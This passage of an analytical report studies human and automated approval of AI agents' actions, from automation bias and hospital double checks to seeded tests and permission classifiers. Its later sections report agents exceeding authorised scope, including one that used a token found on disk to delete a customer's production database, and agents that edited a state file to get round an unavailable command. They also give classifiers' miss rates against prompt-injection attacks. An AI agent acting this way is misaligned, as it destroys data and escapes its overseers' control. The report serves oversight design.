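In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on whether a second crew member protects against automation bias, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Of 144 students, 48 flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 worked in crews of two. A computer prompted them to press certain buttons. It was usually right, but six times it failed to announce an event and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate.

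Following a wrong instruction is the error most like approving an agent's bad proposal. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. If crews had followed a wrong instruction only when both members made the error, and the members' errors had been unrelated, they would have followed fewer than two of the six.

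Only the pilot in each crew pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to speak up to prevent the error. This is an important difference from the retailer's gateway, which requires both people to approve and so gives the second a decision of her own. The co-pilots' workload was more realistic. Like most approvers, they had other work to do, in their case 75 multiplication problems to work on during the flights.

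A parallel simulator study at NASA Ames found that crews of trained pilots also made these errors. Skitka points out that the study included no pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

### Less checking with a partner

People may check less when they know someone else is checking too, an effect psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested this in two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring an automated system and cross-checking its work. The setting may have resembled that of a related experiment, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey), whose tasks imitated work in a chemical plant's control room.

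Some of Cymek's participants monitored the system alone, and others shared the job with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners detected no more failures than one person did alone. Participants who had partners but expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did have an advantage over a single person.

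A similar loss of effort would remove much of the benefit of dual authorisation. The table below applies a 25% reduction to the two catch rates from the approval experiments:

| One approver alone catches | Correlation between misses | Two approvers with full effort catch | Two approvers who each catch 25% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | 0 | 84% | 69% |
| 59.6% | 0.5 | 72% | 57% |
| 13.6% | 0 | 25% | 19% |
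| 13.6% | 0.5 | 19% | 15% |

In the second row, the pair does slightly worse than one person at twice the cost. If the two approvers' misses were unrelated, each would have to catch about 39% less than they would alone before the pair did worse than one person. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, a 21% drop would be enough.

The size of the effect may be different for approvers. Cymek's participants could stop looking at the automated system, whereas an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. A loafing approver would still click, but she might not open the access log first. The loss could be larger in a long working day than in a laboratory. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes a later study of people who re-check a robot's work, and reports that the researchers expect motivation to fall much further in long, routine shifts with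 little feedback. They also note that people in a laboratory know someone is watching them.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Studies of this practice look at trained people doing their real jobs, which the cockpit and control-room experiments did not.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The three randomised trials all leaned towards a benefit, but each had a serious weakness:

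| Trial | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 129,234 doses on wards for older patients | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses, 2.98 with one | Some errors counted only if staff reported them |
| 5,238 insulin injections | Odds of an error 15% lower with two nurses, which could be due to chance | Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors, while researchers searched records for the others |
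| 43 pairs of nurses treating a simulated patient | 33% noticed a wrong dose with a double check, 9% without; 100% and 54% noticed a wrong drug | The two groups handled different drugs |

The third trial is the most relevant to approval because the researchers planted the errors and watched whether nurses caught them. But the double-check group handled insulin, which nurses may treat with more care whether or not a double check is required.

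A large observational study suggests that the overall benefit is hard to find because second checks are rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. The second nurse checked independently, without hints from the first, for only 36 of them (1%). For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose she had calculated. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

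Where the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. This result applies only to primed checks, because just 36 checks were independent, far too few to judge. For another 1,577 doses the second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 26% of them. Those doses had 29% lower odds of an error than those without one. Nurses may check better when they have a reason to want a second opinion, or more careful nurses may be the ones who ask for it. The study cannot separate these explanations.

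Double-checking was also expensive, at an average of 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Two people can go through the right steps and still overlook an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* studied emergency teams treating simulated children. When the nurses reached the double check, 29 errors could still be corrected, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognise it as wrong.

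*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The causes included interruptions, time pressure, a crowded medication room, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check was unnecessary. The retailer's approvers could face most of these problems.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices replies to Koyama and colleagues. It agrees that good studies are scarce but still favours independent double checks if hospitals use them selectively. Both positions fit the evidence, since hospitals have hardly tested independent double checks outside simulations.

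An approval system has a clear advantage over a hospital ward, where two nurses usually stand beside the same patient and talk. The retailer's gateway can withhold the first person's answer until the second has decided. The two could still message each other, but the second person would not see the first answer by default. However, a nurse can compare the medicine with a prescription, while the engineer who checks the deletion of customers_2019 has no document showing whether the table should exist, so her task may be harder.

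### Shared responsibility and deference

Reduced effort and deference could both explain these results. People may check less carefully if they believe that someone else will also check, and they may defer to a colleague if they know, or think they know, what that colleague has decided. A junior nurse may suspect a mistake but not correct a more senior nurse, and Koyama and colleagues report that observers saw this happen in the simulated trial.

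The two mechanisms predict different patterns:

| | Reduced effort | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks less well | Both approvers | Mainly the second |
| What causes it | Knowing that someone else will check | Seeing the first answer, or knowing who gave it |
| When it should be worst | When nobody can tell who missed a problem | When the first approver is senior or has a good reputation |
| Effect of hiding the first answer | Little or none | Large |
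| Effect of individual feedback | Large | Small, unless people feel safe to disagree |

Reduced effort could explain Cymek's results, because feedback on individual performance removed the loss. Deference fits the hospital results better, since the second nurse nearly always heard the first nurse's information. Neither is needed to explain the Citibank case, where three people approved the Revlon payment because they shared a false belief about the software.

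A second approver who cannot see the first approver's answer may still defer if she knows who the first approver is and trusts their work. If the gateway also hides the first approver's name, she has less reason to assume that the request has already passed a good check.

#### When a partner increases effort

A colleague's presence can also make people work harder. The older experiments that Skitka reviews had mixed results. In one, 93% of participants thought of more word associations with other people present than alone. In another, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching a screen for brief flashes.

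Evidence from software is indirect. Studies of AI-written code have counted reviews and comments without isolating what a second human reviewer finds. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared people who programmed with only an AI assistant to people who also had a human partner. Pairs used a smaller share of AI-written code. Participants felt most responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when both partners could see each other's prompts and the AI's answers. But the study was about learning to program together, and feeling responsible does not show that the pairs caught more mistakes.

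Approvers may feel less responsible when they share a decision with another person than when they share it with an automated check. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered an imagined case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a person. The difference is small, and the study measured blame in an imagined case rather than effort in a real one.

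### Sagan's redundancy argument

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. The argument matters for approval because it applies to any system that adds people in order to add safety. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, sets out its three parts:

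1. Common-mode error: an added component can bring down the whole system. A spare aircraft engine can catch fire and destroy the plane, and an added guard can turn out to be working for the terrorists.
2. Social shirking: each guard does less because the others are there.
3. Overcompensation: people take more risks because they feel better protected.

Each part depends on conditions that may not hold for approvers. The first part applies only if the added person can do serious harm. A dishonest guard can open a gate, but if two named people must both agree to a payment, a dishonest approver cannot release it alone. The danger is greater under a rule that accepts any two approvals from a group, because every new member is another possible accomplice.

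The second part depends on how quickly effort falls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on this and that Sagan's conclusion changes with the assumption. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn also tried reducing everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion instead. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, the total effectiveness is:

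| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards do better than one in every column, even under Sagan's assumption. Shirking of this size is therefore a stronger argument against a fourth or fifth approver than against a second. The retailer cannot rely on the exact figures, because approvers who read the same screen tend to miss the same things.

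Overcompensation requires someone to relax another safeguard. The retailer might raise its payment limit because two people now approve each payment, or the buyer might stop checking invoices before her agent submits them. In a simulation by Ghaffarzadegan, overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. Infiltration reduced security in a model where the organisation kept hiring guards without improving its ability to supervise them.

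Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and that Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, since each may not be able to do the whole job. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, argue that a backup's value depends on how common shared failures are, how many backups there already are and what another one costs. They consider general criticism of redundancy misguided and would rather engineers reduced the shared causes of failure.

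Extra people can also make new protections possible. Bunn points out that a guard force may be too small for a two-person rule, which is routine in handling nuclear weapons. This argument is strongest when the threat is a dishonest insider, the problem that dual authorisation handles best.

### What restores independence

#### Separate decisions

Separate decisions help most when misses are random. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a letter T among many Ls, showed them each display twice, and compared their errors. Most misses were random. Someone who overlooked a T once might well see it the next time, so a second observer should also help.

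Two people who do not confer can do much better than one. *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which 16 people with no security training saw nine objects for half a second and judged whether a target was among them. Detection improved greatly when Corbett and Munneke combined the estimates of two people who had "no interaction whatsoever". Combining estimates is different from giving each person a veto, but both methods need each person to judge without the other's influence.

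An approver's misses are probably less random than those of someone glancing at a picture. In the study of hidden software defects, nine of 12 programmers fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed the error that merged classes. If two programmers worked separately on each defect, both would fail on the billing error 6% of the time and on the merging error 84% of the time, an average of 45%. If their failures were unrelated across the two defects, the average would be 34%. The difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.46 between their failures, even though neither influenced the other. Defects more alike in difficulty would produce less overlap.

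#### Different knowledge and roles

Pairing approvers who have different knowledge can reduce the overlap in what they miss. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* shows mathematically that two components deliberately designed to be different can be more reliable as a pair than two components that fail independently.

Suppose half of the retailer's bad requests contain a technical mistake and half would disrupt the business. An engineer misses 20% of the technical problems and 80% of the business ones, while a colleague from refunds does the reverse. Each misses 50% overall. If they work separately, the pairs compare as follows:

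| Pair | Both miss a technical problem | Both miss a business problem | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 4% | 64% | 66% |
| Two people with unrelated misses | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| One engineer and one person from refunds | 16% | 16% | 84% |

A second approver helps because each person's strengths cover the other's weaknesses. The benefit would shrink if both relied on the same misleading line on the approval screen. Jones (2025), writing about engineering systems, warns that external events and shared vulnerabilities can still cause joint failures. The gateway should therefore give each approver the facts that suit her role. The engineer could start from the backup and the table's structure, and her colleague from the list of refunds due next quarter. No experiment has tested this arrangement on agents' actions.

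#### Individual accountability and training

The most direct evidence that effort can be restored is Cymek's finding that people checked properly when they expected feedback on their own performance. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), a study of routine error-checking, similarly found that accountability can increase accuracy and time spent on the task. It also found that a person's position in a redundant system can strengthen or obscure that accountability.

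Telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them check carefully. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

In Skitka's experiment, training reduced one kind of error. Students who learned about automation bias and how to prevent it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. A similar reminder above the retailer's "allow" button would probably not help much.

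Approvers can be accountable to each other and still decide separately. Once both have answered, the gateway can show each of them what the other decided and which facts she checked. Each approver knows that a colleague will see her work, but neither can copy the other's answer.

This gives approvers less than Cymek's participants expected, because a colleague's opinion doesn't establish who was right. The retailer may not discover for months, if ever, that an approval was a mistake. To give approvers feedback on what they miss, it needs to seed test actions whose correct answers it already knows.

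## Testing an approval step and strengthening it

Airports already run seeded tests on screeners, the officers who check X-ray pictures of passengers' bags for rare threats. In a technique called threat image projection, the X-ray system inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into these pictures and records whether the screener reports each one. The retailer can test its approvers in much the same way.

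### Running a seeded test

1. Choose realistic bad actions. Past incidents, near misses and refused requests are good sources, such as an invoice with a changed bank account.
2. Make them harmless, so that approving one changes nothing.
3. Let software insert them at random among real requests.
4. Record each decision, the time it took and the approver's reason.
5. Tell the approver straight afterwards that the request was a test, and point out the fact that should have stopped it.

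The retailer's screen must show the same record that the approver signs, so the second step can't just swap the text of a prompt, as Anthropic's experiment did. Instead, the retailer's gateway can create a complete record addressed to a test executor, a program with no access to the database or the bank, so that a valid signature releases nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an audit that lets its result alter live data "converts a test into an incident".

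The same work recommends following a proposed action from approval to the final change in the data. The tester checks that a refusal blocks every path to the action and that a modified action needs a new approval. These checks run real commands, so the retailer should do them on a copy of its system.

Approvers must not be able to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 seeded images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for signs of a fake, their scores rise but passengers are no safer. The retailer's approvers could similarly learn that an unfamiliar supplier always means a test, so the tests should use the names of real suppliers,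 tables and agents.

In each test, a careful approver should also be able to find evidence that the action is bad. If the screen omits that evidence, a wrong approval is a failure of the screen rather than the approver.

To measure correlated misses directly when an action needs two approvers, the gateway should send both the same test and count how often both miss it. The retailer should also ask an expert to judge a sample of the real requests that approvers refused, because tests that use only bad actions can't reveal false refusals.

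### Evidence from airport screening

Seeded scores predict how well people find real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. In the airport's covert tests, auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of them. A screener whose seeded score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

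But screeners found a larger share of the seeded images than of the smuggled items, so the retailer should treat a catch rate measured with seeded items as a probable overestimate.

Seeding can also improve detection, at least in simple laboratory tasks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. In some blocks, they added extra trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. This raised the share of targets found in the ordinary trials from 68% to 76% in one experiment and from 69% to 74% in another, while false alarms stayed very rare.

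When students searched for both T and O but every test trial contained the same letter, the tests helped them find more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked sooner at shapes resembling the usual test letter but did not inspect more shapes. If the retailer seeds only false deletions, its approvers may get no better at noticing false invoices.

The students improved even when nobody told them which trials were tests, so the main cause was probably that targets seemed more common. Suppose that at the retailer one real request in a thousand is bad and 3% of all requests are tests, close to the 2.9% of bags in Buser and colleagues' data. The odds that a request is good then fall from 999:1 to about 31:1, and the approver has more reason to look for problems. She may also refuse more good requests. The effect would probably fade if the tests stopped.

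Becker and colleagues also cite research that found detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that did not. Nobody appears to have tested whether seeding improves the approval of AI agents' actions.

Buser and colleagues warn that feedback may lead screeners to assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test image. If an approver refuses a request and then learns that it was not a test, the refusal must stand.

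### How many tests are enough

Suppose the retailer's approvers catch 12 of 20 seeded actions. The observed catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, a result of 12 or more would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 81%, a result of 12 or fewer would be equally unlikely. More tests narrow the range:

| Caught | Observed catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
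|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 240 of 400 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If approvers miss a share m of bad actions, the chance that they miss none of n tests is:

chance of no misses = (1 − m)ⁿ

If the miss rate is 5%, the chance of no misses in 60 tests is 4.6%. A run of 60 tests without a miss therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit, so showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 tests without a miss.

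These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the bad actions the retailer faces. Testing with sixty copies of one false deletion would mainly measure how well people recognise that deletion.

Comparing individual approvers takes more tests than most organisations can run quickly. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 seeded images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 images on average.

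If 3% of the 80 requests an approver handles each day were tests, she would see 100 tests in about 42 working days and 214 in about 89. At five minutes each, the tests would take 12 minutes of her day. The retailer could measure a team of five in a couple of weeks, but it should not discipline anyone over a few misses.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%, the retailer would need about 80 tests before changing the approval step and 80 after.

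### Approval rates, decision times and logs

An approval rate depends mainly on how many of the requests are good. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of synthetic ones in which an agent went too far.

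Decision times are also a poor substitute for a measured catch rate. Yan's participants took about half as long per decision as the volunteers who saw short descriptions in another experiment, yet caught a larger share of bad actions. This means that nobody can convert a time into a catch rate, though not that faster approvers are better, because the tasks differed. A very short time is still a useful warning, since nobody can read a six-line screen in one second.

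AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging who made each decision, when and why. A complete log helps an investigator after something goes wrong. Until then, an approved bad action looks the same in the log as an approved good one, so the log can't show how many bad actions the approvers missed. A seeded test can measure how often they miss them, because the retailer knows the right answer to each test request in advance.

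### Choosing a remedy

If the catch rate is too low, the pattern of misses can suggest what to add:

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | Tired or hurried approvers overlook recognisable dangers | It blocks some good actions, and someone must maintain its rules |
| Waiting period | Someone notices a mistake or a stolen account only after approval | Delay |
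| Reversible execution | The harm appears only after the action has run | Storage, and no protection against leaks |
| Narrower permissions | The agent goes beyond its task | Some tasks stop because the agent lacks access |
| Approval of whole plans | Approvers see too many requests with too little context | One careless approval releases many actions |

### Automated checks

The best-documented automated check is auto mode in Claude Code. It caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, while paid testers caught 13.6%. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

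Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and an instruction planted in that text can't reach the classifier directly.

A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. For the retailer's 1,000 actions an hour, that would mean four wrongly blocked actions instead of 85. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

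#### Results in production and under attack

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged production sessions, serious unrequested harm also occurred less often in auto mode sessions (2.4%) than in manually approved ones (6.3%). Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Users' choice of mode and the way Anthropic's safety systems flagged sessions could each explain part of the gap. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower the auto mode figure even if the classifier had prevented nothing.

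Testing with deliberate attacks gives a more direct measure. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Part of that improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had already studied. On a set of attacks that Apollo kept secret, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2% of those it had caught before. Those changes would reduce a 12% miss rate to about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

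Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and repeats of one scenario are not independent tests. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate.

The classifier also had few successful attacks to stop, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. A check made a clearer difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 6% with automated review.

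#### Results on ambiguous instructions

Automated checks do far worse when the user's instruction doesn't state its limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and clearing up old files. Each task has a clear goal, but the instruction may not specify which objects the agent may act on. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

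Many actions bypassed the classifier, which was part of the problem. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without a check, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits of this kind. When the usual command was unavailable, agents achieved the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

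OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar limit. Its reviewer examines an action only when the agent asks to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and received no review, which is safe only if the sandbox contains nothing very important.

Missing information explains most of the remaining errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the AmPermBench tasks. The checks missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. In one task, for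 example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say that it should delete only the user's own.

The researchers then added a statement of the permitted limits to each request and put the same actions to the same checks:

| Product | Missed without the limits | Missed with them | Good actions blocked without the limits | Good actions blocked with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
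| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the original results because a check can give a different result when it is repeated. Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. Stronger models did not consistently improve the results.

Some errors remained even with the limits stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. The retailer should have a fixed rule that the reviewer can never approve an action outside the permitted limits on the grounds that its risk is low.

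#### Why the figures differ

| Bad actions | Check | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | Auto mode | 12%, then 7% |
| Synthetic cases of agents going too far | Codex Auto-review | 10% |
| 52 real cases of agents going too far | Auto mode | 17% |
| AmPermBench, limits unstated | Auto mode | 81% of all, 70% of those checked |
| AmPermBench, limits stated | Auto mode, newer version | 8% |

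Sending passwords to a stranger is suspicious whatever the user asked for, but a command that deletes a colleague's old files can look identical to one that deletes the user's own, and only the unstated rule distinguishes them. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous. The table omits the production comparison because it gives no miss rate.

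No study has tested people on the AmPermBench actions. The user who wrote the instruction would know whose files they meant, but the retailer's engineer might not if the request came from a colleague's agent.

#### Combining the check with people

An automated check offers little protection against a dishonest user or a stolen account. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's own message contained the instruction for it. The retailer still needs two people to authorise a £60,000 payment, because the buyer's instruction may itself be fraudulent.

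*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who still review high-stakes production changes themselves, as Anthropic advises. An engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how well an automated check and human approvers work together by planting flaws throughout agents' work and counting those that both miss. The retailer could insert some of these tests before the check and others directly into the approvers' queue. If all of them went through the check first, it might stop so many that the retailer couldn't estimate the approvers' own catch rate.

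### Waiting periods and reversible execution

Railway, a cloud hosting company, changed how it handles deletions after an AI coding agent deleted the production database of a customer, PocketOS. Railway says the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's API, which deleted the data immediately. At the time, data deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours.

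PocketOS at first thought the data was unrecoverable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, but Railway later restored it. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours, however it was deleted.

This design combines reversible execution with a waiting period, because the data becomes unavailable at once but is permanently deleted later. It protects against a mistake that everyone missed at first, if someone notices it in time. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a thread on Railway's support site, a customer asked for help after the 48 hours had passed, and an employee replied that the data was gone.

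The retailer would have the same problem with customers_2019, because the refund program reads it only once a quarter. The waiting period has to be longer than the longest gap between uses of the data.

A recovery system may also cover only some ways of destroying data. A second thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, is about a command that deleted tables inside a database. The reply distinguished this from the PocketOS case, in which the agent had deleted the whole storage volume and triggered Railway's safeguards. The retailer should test recovery separately for each kind of deletion its agents can perform.

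Keeping deleted data takes up storage and may conflict with a customer's request to erase their personal details. It also can't undo a sent email or a leaked file, so for those actions the delay has to come before execution.

A waiting period before execution suits payments. The gateway could hold an approved £60,000 payment overnight and notify the buyer and the finance manager, either of whom could cancel it. This gives them time to discover a stolen approver's account or an invoice that a hurried approver misread. The supplier gets its money a day later. Urgent payments would need an exception, which a thief would try to use.

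The delay helps because it gives another person or new information time to arrive. Making the same approver wait before she can click is less promising. In earlier search experiments that Becker and colleagues review, a forced delay before answering did not stop people from missing rare targets.

### Narrower permissions

Least privilege can stop a bad action that the approver missed. In the PocketOS case, the agent could not have deleted the database if the token it used had allowed only the task it was doing.

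It is difficult to predict which permissions each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared models that choose an agent's permissions from a description of its task. The more cautious model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and a more generous one did so in 11%. At those rates, if the retailer's agents handle 50 tickets an hour, between five and eleven tickets would stall each hour until someone granted the missing access. The access requests would add to the approvers' queue, and people might grant them by habit.

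Stating the limits in the instruction also changes what agents try to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the limits included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

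The researchers took these limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. But a marketing manager who asks an agent to tidy the customer database may not know which tables are off limits. The retailer would do better to have each team record which tables it owns and who may delete them, and have the gateway add those rules to every task. The rules take work to set up and keep current, and the experiment did not test incomplete or outdated ones.

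### Approving whole plans

An approver who sees a whole plan can judge how its steps fit together, which is difficult when they arrive as 20 separate prompts. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than individual prompts. For the database job, the engineer might read that the agent intends to remove duplicate rows from six tables and then drop three tables it considers unused. She could strike customers_2019 from the plan before any work began.

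The approved plan should specify limits that the gateway can enforce, such as the names of the tables and the maximum number of rows. If the plan is only "remove unused tables", the agent still decides what counts as unused. The agent also writes the plan before doing the work, so it may discover halfway through that it needs a different step. Each change needs a new approval, so a job with many changes could produce almost as many interruptions as before.

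A mistake in reviewing a plan does more harm, because one click can release 20 actions. The retailer should therefore use plan approval for routine steps and keep separate approvals for the most dangerous ones. Even if a plan includes deleting the only backup, the executor should wait for two signatures on that deletion. These should be given when the agent is ready to run it and the screen can show the current state of the data.
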